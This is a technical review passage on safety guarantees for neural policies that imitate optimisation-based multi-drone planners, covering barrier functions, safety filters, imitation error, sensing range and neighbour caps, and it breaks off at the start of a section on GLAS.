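# Safety guarantees in neural policies that imitate multi-drone planners

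## What the planner guarantees and what imitation copies

Multi-drone motion planning is the task of moving several drones through shared airspace so that each reaches its goal without hitting the others or exceeding its motors' limits. An optimisation-based planner searches for a trajectory that minimises an objective function while satisfying a list of constraints, and it repeats the search several times a second as the drones move. Because the constraints are explicit in the problem, designers can often prove that the planned motions obey them. A neural policy is a network that maps what one drone observes to a command or a short trajectory. Engineers can train such a network to imitate the planner and then fly the drones with the network alone.

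Researchers train networks to imitate planners for speed and to get by with less information. For a single drone among obstacles, *PILOT* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports about 54 milliseconds per planning step for the planner and about 9 for the network that imitates it. Some planners are already fast, though. *Online Distributed Trajectory Planning for Quadrotor Swarm with Feasibility Guarantee* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports planning for 60 drones in 15.5 milliseconds per drone on a laptop. But that planner needs every other drone's position, goal and previous trajectory, plus a map of the free space. A drone that senses and communicates only nearby has only partial access to this information.

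### A crossing, and three properties

Suppose two small quadrotors fly at 1 m/s along perpendicular lines and would reach the crossing point at the same moment. Their centres must stay at least 0.3 m apart. If one holds its speed and the other drops back by a distance δ, the smallest gap between them is δ/√2, so the second drone has to drop back about 0.42 m. With acceleration limited to 2 m/s², the quickest way is to brake for 0.46 seconds and speed up again for another 0.46, which almost stops the drone in between. If it starts braking only half a second before it would reach the crossing point, it still comes within 0.25 m of the other drone.

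The 0.3 m is the *minimum separation*, the smallest allowed distance between the centres of two drones. Park and colleagues use this figure horizontally, for drones of 0.15 m radius, and double it vertically because the air that rotors push down disturbs a drone below. The bounds on speed and acceleration are *kinodynamic limits*, which can also cover jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and thrust. *Smoothness* means that the trajectory and its derivatives are continuous, so that the flight controller can track it. The braking manoeuvre above is not smooth because its acceleration jumps instantly from −2 to +2 m/s². A quadrotor cannot do this, since it accelerates sideways only by tilting, which takes time.

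A property can enter the optimisation problem as a hard constraint, a condition that every admissible solution must meet. Park and colleagues build each trajectory from polynomial segments of 0.2 seconds, each shaped by a handful of *control points*. The curve never leaves the smallest convex shape that contains its control points, and the same holds for its velocity and acceleration. A speed limit of 1 m/s therefore means that neighbouring control points may differ by at most 4 cm along each axis, and this rule covers every instant of the segment. Separation is harder to enforce because the set of positions at least 0.3 m from another drone has a hole in it, and optimisers handle such sets badly. The planner instead places a separating plane between each pair of drones and keeps each drone's control points on its own side, with a margin.

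A planner can instead use a penalty, a term in the objective that grows with the violation. A penalty doesn't guarantee safety, because the optimal trajectory may still violate the separation limit. Suppose a detour that yields a separation of x metres adds x² to the objective, and falling short of the required 0.3 m adds w(0.3 − x)². The optimal x is 0.3w/(1 + w), which is 0.27 m for w = 10, 0.297 m for w = 100, and below 0.3 m for every finite weight. A penalty proportional to the shortfall can achieve the full 0.3 m if its weight is large enough and a safe trajectory exists. If none exists, the optimiser returns an unsafe one without reporting an error.

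The teacher in *PILOT* has a nominal clearance of 0.75 m from obstacles, but the solver may reduce it for a penalty. The teacher reached its goal in all 100 trials in each of six simulated arenas, but its closest approach to an obstacle averaged between 0.52 and 0.68 m, depending on the arena. When Park and colleagues sent 20 simulated drones through a small random forest, EGO-Swarm, which handles collisions through its cost function, succeeded in half the runs, while their own planner succeeded in all of them. Penalties are still common. The swarm planner in *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025), for example, includes obstacle avoidance, dynamic feasibility and clearance between drones as weighted terms in its cost function.

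The form of a trajectory guarantees some properties before any optimisation. A polynomial has continuous derivatives of every order, so a trajectory made of polynomial segments needs smoothness constraints only at the joins. However, no type of curve guarantees by itself that two drones will stay apart.

### What the guarantee rests on

Park and colleagues assume in their proof that the drones start without a collision and follow their trajectories accurately, that the free space is known, and that every drone receives the others' positions, goals and previous plans without delay or loss.

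Even then, a planner could steer a drone into a situation where no trajectory satisfies every constraint, leaving the planner with nothing to output. *Recursive feasibility* rules this out by guaranteeing that a planner with a safe plan now will also have one at the next step.

The usual proof that the solver always has a solution reuses the old plan. In Park and colleagues' planner, each plan covers one second in five equal segments, and a constraint makes the drone stand still during the last one. After 0.2 seconds, the drone has flown the first segment. The remaining four, followed by another 0.2 seconds of standing still, form a complete plan for the next second. If every drone extends its old plan this way, the plans still don't collide, and the planner draws the new separating planes between them, so they satisfy the new constraints. The solver therefore has at least one solution, and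 the same argument applies at every later step.

The safety argument does not require drones to exchange messages. Studt and Schildbach (2026), in *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing*, give each drone a fallback plan that ends in a safe stop, inside a region that stays disjoint from the other drones' regions. The fallback and the main plan share their first input, so after any step the rest of the fallback is still available. Each drone works out its neighbours' regions from their observed states. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) also uses a fallback trajectory to prove recursive feasibility. Instead of messages, Studt and Schildbach rely on sensing, and they assume that each drone detects every neighbour whose possible stopping region overlaps its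 own. They also assume that the drones move exactly as the model predicts, with no disturbance.

Real drones do not follow their planned trajectories exactly. In a flight of about 70 seconds with ten quadrotors in a maze, Park and colleagues found that tracking error sometimes brought drones closer than the desired safe distance, though none touched. The safety margin absorbed this error, which the theorem leaves out. A motion-capture system supplied the positions and one laptop computed all the trajectories, so the flight hardly tested the assumption that messages arrive without delay. There is some evidence on late messages from simulation, where the quadrotor team in *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2026), which replans twice a second with a learned high-level planner, coped with a total delay of 0.2 seconds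 and did worse at 0.4 and 0.6. These results measure performance, and a proof that assumes no delay covers none of these cases.

### Control barrier functions and safety filters

A planner constrains a whole trajectory. A *control barrier function* yields a condition on the command at a single instant, which makes it easier to attach to a neural policy. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative when the system is safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory: the command must keep dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. In the simplest case α is a constant, and the condition reads

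dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

So h may fall, but more slowly as it nears zero, and it never crosses zero. Under mild regularity conditions, any controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the state in the safe set if it starts there. If a disturbance pushes the state out, the controller drives it back by satisfying the same inequality.

For two drones, h can be the squared distance between them minus 0.3². A simplified model, the *single integrator*, assumes that each drone takes on any commanded velocity at once. If the drones are 1 m apart and flying straight at each other, and α is 1 per second, then h = 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. At a closing speed v, h changes at the rate −2v, so the condition allows v up to 0.455 m/s. A policy that commands 0.5 m/s for each drone breaks the condition, because the closing speed is then 1 m/s. The smallest correction slows each drone to about 0.23 m/s. The permitted closing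 speed falls to 0.16 m/s at a distance of 0.5 m and to zero at 0.3 m.

A *safety filter* automates the correction. Among the commands that meet the condition, it finds the one closest to the proposed command by solving a small optimisation problem. A command that already meets the condition therefore passes through unchanged. The Robotarium, a remote-access laboratory for swarm robotics, runs a safety filter on commands from outside users. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a filter that treats the robots as single integrators, applies a barrier condition to pairs of robots and updates more than 30 times a second.

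The head-on example shows two limitations. First, the filter can only slow these drones down, because any sideways motion would be a larger change than necessary, so they end up safe but stuck, facing each other at 0.3 m. Second, the filter models each drone as a single integrator, which can change velocity instantly. With α = 20, it would leave a pair closing at 1 m/s alone until they were 0.35 m apart, then require each to decelerate at more than 8 m/s², which is four times the limit in the crossing example and more than a quadrotor can achieve. A *double integrator*, which takes acceleration as its command, is more realistic but needs a more complex barrier condition that accounts for braking distance.

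### Copying the teacher

The simplest form of imitation is *behaviour cloning*. Engineers record what the planner does in many situations and fit a network to the records with supervised learning, usually by minimising an average error. When the policy runs on each drone separately, its input must be local. In *Curriculum Imitation Learning of Distributed Multi-Robot Policies*, Roche, Sebastián and Montijano (2025) get local inputs from recordings of a whole team by keeping only the neighbours' states, expressing them relative to the robot's own position, and adding random noise to mimic imperfect sensors.

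Imitation trains the student to copy the teacher's outputs, but doesn't give it the solver that enforces the constraints. In *PILOT*, for example, the student outputs the same kind of control points as its teacher. The teacher meets its speed and acceleration limits as hard constraints and matches the joins between segments exactly. For the student, these requirements and obstacle clearance are only penalties in the training loss, and nothing enforces them during flight. Zhang and colleagues state that *PILOT* has no formal guarantees. The student reached its goal in 83 to 100 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent for the teacher.

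Cloning also doesn't teach the student to recover from bad states, because a competent teacher rarely enters them. *The Holy Grail of Multi-Robot Planning* (Prorok, Blumenkamp and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as a major limitation of copying centralised planners. The standard remedy is *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). It first trains a policy on the teacher's runs. It then repeatedly runs the policy, records what the teacher would have done in each state the policy reached, adds those answers to the data and retrains.

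A planner makes a good DAgger teacher because it can label as many states as computing time allows. But recursive feasibility guarantees a solution only in states that the planner's own plans lead to. If the policy has brought two drones within 0.25 m of each other, a planner with a hard 0.3 m separation constraint has no solution and can't provide a label.

### Why a small imitation error is not safety

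A policy with a very low average training error may still break the constraints. The plainest reason is that near-collisions are rare in the data. Suppose a policy's velocity command is off by 0.02 m/s in 99.8 per cent of the recorded states and by 0.5 m/s in the other 0.2 per cent. Its average error is only 0.021 m/s, but if the 0.2 per cent are the close encounters, that average is useless as evidence of safety. Deriving a bound on collisions from the training loss requires further assumptions, of the kind used in work on distilled safety filters.

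Errors also compound, because a small mistake takes the drone slightly outside the training data, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. Ross and colleagues showed that if a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the teacher's states, its extra penalty over T steps, relative to the teacher, can reach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and 500 steps, that is 250, half the worst possible total. For DAgger the extra penalty is about uTε, or 0.5u here, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. When the teacher can recover quickly, u is small. The teacher cannot recover from a collision, so in that case u grows with T and DAgger's advantage in the bound disappears.

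Those bounds count wrong actions, which suits a choice between a few options. A drone's velocity command is continuous, and the policy almost never matches it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the outlook is then much worse. They construct problems where the execution error exceeds the training error by a factor that grows like 1.05^H with the number of steps H, up to a ceiling, even though the system is stable, the teacher is smooth and the training error is small. At ten commands a second, that factor is about 130 after ten seconds and 17,000 after twenty.

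The proof relies on the fact that two different systems can produce demonstrations too similar to tell apart, even though the policy that stabilises one destabilises the other. The result holds for smooth policies whose action is a deterministic function of the current state, apart from noise that does not depend on the state. It also assumes that the learner has only the teacher's demonstrations and does not know the dynamics. Someone imitating a drone planner usually has a decent model of the drone and can query the planner at will, so the theorem does not predict that a given drone policy will diverge. It does show that, in general, a small training error alone does not guarantee a small flight error.

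Some methods avoid this result, though researchers disagree about why they work. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of commands and the robot executes several before the policy receives a new observation. A policy that outputs short trajectories can work this way. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking prevents the exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback from the policy, and they argue that a low-level controller tracking position commands supplies that stability. They also prove that adding noise to the teacher's commands during data collection helps in less stable systems, without DAgger's repeated queries. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) traces the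 benefit mainly to the use of earlier observations, which have drifted less from the training data. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small errors into twelve robot manipulation tasks and found that states which clearly damp them were rare, while amplification was common. A drone with a good position controller may well tolerate errors better than these manipulation tasks do, but anyone who relies on the stability assumption should measure it with neighbours present, since they react to the drone's errors too.

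The remaining reason, which would apply even if the network fitted its data perfectly, is that the teacher acts on information the student lacks, such as where a neighbour is heading or what lies behind an obstacle. The same local observation can therefore come with different teacher actions. In *PILOT*'s narrow-gap arena, a student given a history of camera images succeeded in 83 per cent of trials, while one given only the current image succeeded in none.

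Squared error handles such conflicts particularly badly. Suppose a drone approaches an obstacle dead ahead, and for the same observation the planner passes it with a sideways offset of 0.4 m, to the left half the time and to the right half the time. A policy that predicts an offset y has an expected squared error of ½(y − 0.4)² + ½(y + 0.4)², which equals y² + 0.16. The minimum is at y = 0, so the best-trained policy flies straight into the obstacle. *RoCUS* (2020) gives the same warning about a ground robot, with the average of left and right "resulting in a head-on collision". A policy that always passes on the left would be safe, but the training loss ranks it as worse because its error is 0.32, twice that of the policy that crashes.

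More data does not help here, because the new data will be split in the same way. A planner that breaks ties consistently only partly helps. If the planner goes left whenever the obstacle is slightly to the right of centre and right otherwise, a continuous policy still has to output zero sideways motion somewhere in between.

One fix is to let the network output several trajectories. The drone policy in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) outputs three candidates with an estimated collision cost for each, and is trained on the teacher's three best trajectories for each situation. This works for avoiding a tree, but two drones that meet head-on must also choose compatible sides. If both pick at random, they will swerve into the same space half the time.

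*Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses imitation more cautiously. Its teacher solves one optimisation problem for every combination of sides on which to pass the obstacles, which makes 32 problems for five obstacles. The network imitates only the choice of sides, and a solver with barrier constraints still computes the command that the robot executes. A wrong choice therefore wastes time or makes the manoeuvre fail, but the constraints still apply. Running the solver also requires part of the computation that imitation was meant to remove.

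## How far a drone must see and how many neighbours it must track

A drone cannot avoid a neighbour it has not detected. Any guarantee of separation under local sensing therefore needs a minimum *sensing radius*, the distance within which a drone detects other drones and obstacles, or a minimum *communication range* if the drones report their positions by radio. This minimum depends on speed and braking power, so it applies to both planners and policies, and training cannot make up for a shorter range. Many policies also have a *neighbour cap*, a limit on how many nearby drones they take as input.

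### The braking bound

Suppose two drones fly head-on at speed v and detect each other at a distance R. During a reaction time τ neither changes course, so the gap shrinks by 2vτ. Then both brake with deceleration a. Each needs v²/(2a) to stop, which closes the gap by another v²/a. If they are to stop at least D apart, then

R ≥ D + 2vτ + v²/a.

The quadrotors in the next example have D = 0.8 m, v = 1.5 m/s, a = 2 m/s² and τ = 0.1 s. The bound is 0.8 + 0.3 + 1.125, or about 2.2 m. At twice the speed it is 5.9 m, because the braking term grows with the square of v. The reaction time τ includes sensing, computing and any message delay, which a later section covers.

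The bound assumes that both drones react. If only one does, stopping isn't enough, because the other keeps coming. The reacting drone has to brake and then back away at 1.5 m/s before the gap stops shrinking. The closing speed falls from 3 m/s to zero at only 2 m/s², and the gap shrinks by 2.25 m in that time, so R rises to 3.35 m. The drone also needs free space behind it for as long as the other keeps coming. This case matters for learned policies because if a policy overlooks a neighbour, the neighbour has to do all the avoiding.

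A static obstacle is easier to handle than another drone because only one drone is moving and has to brake. The sensing range has to cover D + vτ + v²/(2a), where D now includes the obstacle's radius.

### A predictive controller with a limited detection range

A control barrier function can lose its safety guarantee when sensing range is limited. *Safety With Limited Range Sensing Constraints For Fixed Wing Aircraft* (2020) shows this for earlier barrier functions for fixed-wing aircraft and constructs a new one that accounts for the limit. For quadrotors, Goarin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Safe Collision Avoidance in Quadrotor Teams*, keep the barrier function and calculate the sensing range it needs. Their controller contains no neural network, so the result shows what a guarantee requires when there is no imitation error.

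Each quadrotor repeatedly solves its own optimisation problem covering the next second of flight. It chooses four motor thrusts that keep it close to a reference trajectory, subject to a model of its dynamics, its thrust limits and one barrier condition for every drone or obstacle within range. The reference is a smooth, straight path to the goal, planned without regard to anything in the way. The drone has its neighbours' relative positions and velocities but not their plans. The calculation holds each neighbour's velocity constant for the whole second and treats the full relative speed as closing speed, so a neighbour flying past at 2 m/s counts as one approaching at 2 m/s.

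The barrier function is h = R² − D², where R is the current distance and D is again 0.8 m: two radii of 0.2 m plus a 0.4 m gap. Thrust does not change the rate of change of h directly. It changes the drone's acceleration, which appears only in the second derivative. Goarin and colleagues therefore use an *exponential* control barrier function, with the condition

d²h/dt² + 22 dh/dt + 36h ≥ 0.

This amounts to applying the simple barrier condition twice, because the polynomial λ² + 22λ + 36 factors into (λ + 1.78)(λ + 20.2). If the drones start with h ≥ 0 and dh/dt + 1.78h ≥ 0, and the condition above holds from then on, both inequalities stay true.

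All three inequalities must hold when a neighbour comes into range. In the worst case the two drones close at 3 m/s. Then dh/dt is −6R, and if the drone brakes as hard as it can, the second derivative is 2 × 3² + 2 × 2R. Inserting these values gives:

- h ≥ 0 requires R ≥ 0.80 m.
- dh/dt + 1.78h ≥ 0 becomes 1.78(R² − 0.64) − 6R ≥ 0, which requires R ≥ 3.55 m.
- The full condition becomes 36R² − 128R − 5.04 ≥ 0, which requires R ≥ 3.59 m.

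The required range is the largest of the three roots, 3.59 m, and Goarin and colleagues report 3.60 m. Their printed formula takes the minimum instead, which would be 0.80 m. Two drones that first detect each other at that distance while closing at 3 m/s have no room to brake. The "min" must be a mistake for "max", and one coefficient is also missing its minus sign. The corrected formula gives the reported range of 2.48 m for obstacles of 1 m radius, but it gives 1.85 m rather than the reported 1.70 m for the 0.15 m obstacles in the flight test.

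The drones can approach each other by 0.3 m during each 0.1 s solver step, which raises the required range to 3.9 m. The braking bound of 2.2 m also includes this 0.3 m, so the difference of about 1.7 m comes from the barrier condition. Its slower root, 1.78, makes the drones start slowing down long before they physically have to. Different gains would give a different range, and Goarin and colleagues tuned theirs without a detection limit.

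In simulations to check the calculation, two drones swapped places at various speeds, with the detection range reduced until they came closer than the safety distance. The limits found this way match the calculated range. At 1.5 m/s, the drones could still have braked to a stop from 2.2 m, so the controller probably fails below 3.9 m because no solution satisfies its constraints.

The three inequalities apply only at the moment of detection. Whether the barrier condition continues to hold depends on the other drone. At a distance of 3.55 m and a closing speed of 3 m/s, keeping dh/dt + 1.78h above zero requires the closing speed to fall at about 2.8 m/s². Two drones braking at 2 m/s² each can do this, but one alone cannot. If the neighbour doesn't react, the condition fails soon after detection, even though a drone that detected it at 3.9 m still has enough room to back away.

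### Several neighbours at once

The 3.9 m range guarantees that, for each neighbour, at least one command satisfies the barrier condition. With two neighbours, those may be different commands, since braking to avoid one can mean accelerating towards the other.

Goarin and colleagues therefore derive a more conservative range, at which the condition holds on detection whatever the drone does, even if it accelerates straight at the neighbour. The sign of the acceleration term flips, so the inequality becomes 36R² − 136R − 5.04 ≥ 0 and the range is 3.81 m, or 4.11 m with the allowance for time steps. Since every command then satisfies every neighbour's condition, the conditions cannot conflict. With these gains, the conservative range is only about 0.2 m longer than the less conservative one.

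From this they conclude that the whole team stays safe. But their proof shows only that the conditions are compatible at the moment of detection, and conflicts can arise later. Suppose a drone hovers while two others approach it from opposite sides at 1.5 m/s. Any acceleration that helps satisfy one condition makes the other equally harder to satisfy, so the hovering drone's acceleration cancels out when the two conditions are added. The sum turns negative once both neighbours are closer than about 2.1 m, and from then on no command satisfies both conditions. This can happen even if the approaching drones obey their own barrier conditions, which don't make them brake any earlier than that. The hovering drone's solver still fails, because its calculation does not allow for them slowing down.

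Goarin and colleagues simulated up to 10 drones and 20 obstacles, placed at random in a space 16 m square and 1.5 m high, with ten runs for each combination. They compared four sensing ranges: unlimited, the practical ranges of 3.9 m for drones and 2.63 m for obstacles, 2.0 m for both, and 1.0 m for drones with 1.5 m for obstacles. They counted every breach of the safety distance, which is less serious than a collision because the drones touch only at 0.4 m. The shortest ranges led to far more breaches. With the practical ranges, there were none for up to five drones and five obstacles, and at most four in total over the ten runs with ten drones and at least ten obstacles.

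Unlimited range did not bring the count to zero either, because in crowded scenes the drones blocked each other and the solver found no solution. So the calculated range performs almost as well as unlimited range, but even unlimited range doesn't make this controller recursively feasible.

In the flight test, three quadrotors crossed paths among three obstacles and flew back, five times in a row. They kept their safety distances throughout. The controller ran on board about 160 times a second, but the positions came from a motion-capture system, and the drones exchanged them by radio. The 3.9 m sensing limit was set in software, so the flights did not test whether an onboard sensor can detect a small drone at that distance.

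### Field of view and planning horizon

Sufficient sensing range helps only if the sensor covers the direction the danger comes from. *SEAMLiS* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies drones that explore unknown spaces with a forward-looking sensor. To map quickly, such a drone may turn its sensor towards unexplored areas while it flies sideways. It can then discover an obstacle in its path that is closer than its braking distance, v²/(2a), when the safety filter has no admissible command left. *SEAMLiS* adds a second filter that adjusts the drone's heading. This filter lets the drone look around as long as it can still turn back in time, and otherwise points the sensor along the direction of flight. It eliminated collisions with hidden obstacles in simulation and in flights with two small quadrotors.

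The planner must also look far enough ahead in time to use what the drone sees. In *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control*, Mümken, Schwung and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that fly at up to 3 m/s and brake at up to 3 m/s², so stopping from top speed takes one second. Every drone knew the positions of all the others. When the planner looked 0.4 s ahead, drones came closer than the required 0.8 m in 2 of 20 runs with eight drones in open airspace, and the smallest distance was 0.776 m. A planner that extended its horizon to as much as one second when it predicted a conflict kept the required distance in all 120 runs across all scenarios. A planner with a fixed one-second horizon used up its computing budget in all 20 runs with eight drones in open airspace.

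The 0.4 s horizon met the minimum in that work's theory. The theorem still does not cover the two failures, because it assumes the solver finds a solution at every step, and the solver sometimes could not do so with eight drones and such a short horizon.

### What a neighbour cap can guarantee

Goarin and colleagues' controller adds a constraint for every neighbour in range. Many networks instead have a fixed number of inputs, so designers pass them the k nearest neighbours and drop the rest. GLAS, the learned policy in the next section, uses at most six neighbours. This cap limits the distance within which the policy is guaranteed to receive data on every neighbour.

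If drones in a plane must stay at least D apart, six can surround a seventh at exactly that distance, in a regular hexagon. A policy that tracks fewer than six neighbours may therefore miss one even at the minimum separation. A policy that tracks six can miss one only if seven are nearby. Seven drones can all come as close as r = 1.15D, but no closer, by spacing themselves evenly on a circle whose radius r satisfies 2r sin(π/7) = D. For D = 0.8 m, a cap of six is therefore guaranteed to include every neighbour only out to 0.92 m.

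For the braking bound to fit within 0.92 m, both drones must fly at no more than 0.33 m/s. Flying at 1.5 m/s requires covering 2.2 m, which would take a cap of at least 30 tracked neighbours, because a hexagonal grid with 0.8 m spacing has 30 drones within that distance. The same grid has 84 within 3.9 m. In three dimensions, twelve drones can fit at exactly the minimum separation D, so a cap of six guarantees coverage only out to D.

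Drones packed this tightly would be unlikely to fly at 1.5 m/s, so the worst case may never occur. But a guarantee that relies on this has to include it as an explicit assumption, such as a limit on how many drones may enter an area or how fast they may fly in a crowd.

### Nearest first or most dangerous first

Even in a moderately dense swarm, the six nearest neighbours a drone tracks may not include the one it most needs to avoid. For example, two tight formations could meet head-on, each flying at 1.5 m/s. Six followers can fit within 1.39 m behind and beside each leader. They pose no immediate threat because they fly at the leader's velocity, but they fill all six places on its list. Each leader therefore starts tracking the other only when they are 1.39 m apart, even if its sensor has unlimited range. The gap shrinks to 1.09 m during the 0.1 s reaction time, and the drones are still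 closing at almost 1.9 m/s when they touch at 0.4 m.

A drone could instead rank its neighbours by danger. A simple measure is the time until closest approach and the distance at that moment, assuming constant velocities. Mümken and colleagues compute these two numbers to choose their planning horizon, and they would work equally well for ranking. The oncoming leader would rank first, and the followers, which have zero relative velocity, would rank last.

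There is some evidence that networks learn such a ranking by themselves. In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a policy with an *attention* mechanism, which gives each neighbour a weight. In a test with four drones, two on a collision course gave each other weights of 0.61 and 0.57, where each drone's weights add up to 1. When the researchers set all relative velocities in the input to zero, the weights became much more even. They apparently depended more on whether a neighbour was approaching than on how close it was. However, attention only distributes weight among the drones on the list, so it can't account for a drone that the cap has removed.

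Ranking neighbours by current danger can leave out the ones that restrict the drone's escape, because the danger depends on what the drone does next. If the leader brakes for the oncoming drone, the follower 0.8 m behind immediately becomes a threat, with no spare distance left. Ranking also requires the drone to know the positions and velocities of all candidates before it discards any, so it reduces the network's inputs but not the sensing required.

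### Experiments with few visible neighbours

Several studies have varied the number of neighbours each drone can see or the number of drones in the team. They used policies trained by *reinforcement learning* rather than by imitating a planner. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions in simulation and is adjusted to collect more reward. The results are still relevant to imitation, because an imitating policy with the same inputs lacks the same information.

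Tracking only a few neighbours often works well in practice. In *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each drone observes only its nearest neighbour, which was enough to avoid collisions in the paper's experiments. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm*, compared two designs for eight drones among obstacles. Drones that saw only their two nearest neighbours reached their goals without a collision in 95 per cent of cases and had a collision rate of 5 per cent. For drones that saw every neighbour within 4 m, the figures were 89 and 11 per cent.

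More information should not make an ideal policy worse, but the two designs also used different networks. A variable number of neighbours needs a more complicated network, which Huang and colleagues suspect was harder to train. Their result is therefore better evidence about training than about how much a drone needs to know.

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, found the opposite trend. In their swarm, one leader knows the route and ten followers stay with the group using only *lidar*, a laser scanner that measures distances. Among obstacles with gaps of at least 5 m, the swarm succeeded in 26 per cent of runs when each follower tracked five neighbours and 46 per cent when each tracked six. Tracking ten instead of six added only 4 percentage points. Without obstacles, success levelled off at 94 per cent with four neighbours.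 Followers here also fail by losing the group, which has little to do with packing, so the jump at six may not come from the hexagon, even though the drones flew at similar heights.

Choi and colleagues' lidar detected other drones out to about 10 m, well beyond the ranges calculated above. Its vertical field of view, from 7 degrees below the horizon to 52 above, was the tighter limit. It led the policy to keep the swarm flat, and a flat swarm of eleven drones is 4.6 m across. The policy was trained with four followers. Among the same obstacles, its success rate fell from 97 per cent with four followers to 56 per cent with eight and 46 per cent with ten. Choi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of fitting so wide a group through the gaps.

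Batra and colleagues kept the cap at six and increased the team from 8 drones to 128. They tested the original policy, which was trained with eight drones, and versions given some extra training at the new team size. The table gives the collisions per drone per minute.

| Drones in the team | Drones outside the cap | Original policy | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
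| 16 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 48 | 41 | 2.43 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 57 | 5.36 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 121 | 8.63 | 1.37 |

The extra training cut the collision rate at 128 drones by a factor of six without letting the drones see more. Most of the original policy's collisions therefore came from unfamiliar situations, not from the cap. The cause of the rest is less clear. The cap may have contributed, but Batra and colleagues point out that one collision in a dense swarm often sets off others.

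### LEARN: two neighbours and a barrier used only in training

*LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has very small drones track at most two neighbours each. The quadrotor it uses, the Crazyflie, weighs 47 grams and has a processor with 192 kilobytes of memory. Four small distance sensors detect obstacles up to 2 m away. Each drone broadcasts its position and velocity 50 times a second and keeps only the data from its two nearest neighbours. A simple planner supplies a smooth path that ignores obstacles and other drones. The policy, a small attention network, corrects for them and commands the four rotors directly.

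A control barrier function, used only during training, limits the speed at which two drones approach each other to √(4a(R − D)), where a is each drone's maximum acceleration. If both fly head-on at speed v, their closing speed is 2v, so the condition becomes R ≥ D + v²/a, which is the braking bound without the reaction time. Later in training, a safety filter computes what the thrusts should have been, and the policy loses reward in proportion to how much its own thrusts differ. It also loses reward for coming close to the limit or reaching a state in which the filter has no solution. The filter does not run during flight, which saves computing time but leaves nothing to enforce the condition.

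Chiu and colleagues simulated eight drones in two tasks, with 50 trials of each. When all the drones crossed an obstacle field in the same direction, 97.5 per cent of them arrived without a collision, and the whole team did so in 88 per cent of trials. When the drones had to swap sides while crossing, 84 per cent arrived without a collision, and the whole team did so in 48 per cent of trials. With EGO-Swarm 2, a planner whose drones share their intended trajectories, the whole team succeeded in 78 per cent of same-direction trials and 44 per cent of swapping trials. With only 50 trials, the 4-point difference in the swapping task could easily be chance.

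Removing the barrier-based reward lowered whole-team success in the harder task from 48 to 14 per cent and raised the share of drones that hit another from 10 to 26 per cent. The effect depends on the *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward during training and is not needed in flight. *LEARN* uses a critic with a memory. With a critic that had no memory, the barrier reward raised whole-team success only from 30 to 34 per cent, although it still halved the collisions between drones.

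Larger teams did worse. With 24 drones crossing in the same direction, 88 per cent of individual drones succeeded, but the whole team succeeded in only 16 per cent of trials. If failures were independent, the team figure would be about 5 per cent (0.88^24). The actual figure is higher because failures cluster, in part since every collision between drones involves at least two of them. In the harder task, 28 per cent of the drones in a team of 24 collided with another drone, and the whole team succeeded in 6 per cent of trials.

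A short detection range does not explain these collisions. The simulated drones flew at about 0.5 m/s, so even with a deceleration of 2 m/s², two drones meeting head-on need only 0.13 m between them to stop. Reducing the broadcasts from 50 to 5 per second barely changed the results with eight drones, so stale positions were not the main problem. The remaining possible causes are the cap of two neighbours, the crowding among obstacles and the policy's own errors, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

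Chiu and colleagues also flew six real drones through indoor and outdoor obstacle courses at up to 2 m/s, with all computing on board and no motion-capture system, and reported almost no collisions. At that speed, the braking bound without reaction time is D + 2 m for a drone that brakes at 2 m/s², which is more than the 2 m within which the training barrier considered neighbours. Batra and colleagues measured accelerations of up to 7 m/s² on a Crazyflie, which would reduce the braking room to about 0.6 m. Whether 2 m is enough therefore depends on how hard the policy brakes, and no constraint makes it brake at full power.

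## GLAS: a learned policy blended with an analytic safety controller

Unlike the later *LEARN*, *GLAS* (global-to-local autonomy synthesis) runs a safety calculation on every drone during flight. Rivière, Hönig and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate a planner that knows the whole scene, and combined its command with that of a simple controller that pushes drones apart. They proved that the combined command prevents collisions whatever the network outputs, provided the drones behave exactly like single or double integrators.

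### From a global planner to a local policy

The teacher is a centralised planner that computes the trajectories of all robots together, so it can send one robot on a detour to make room for another. Robots that plan with only local information often get stuck in dead ends, for example behind an obstacle that blocks the straight line to the goal. Rivière and colleagues wanted to train a local policy to avoid these dead ends.

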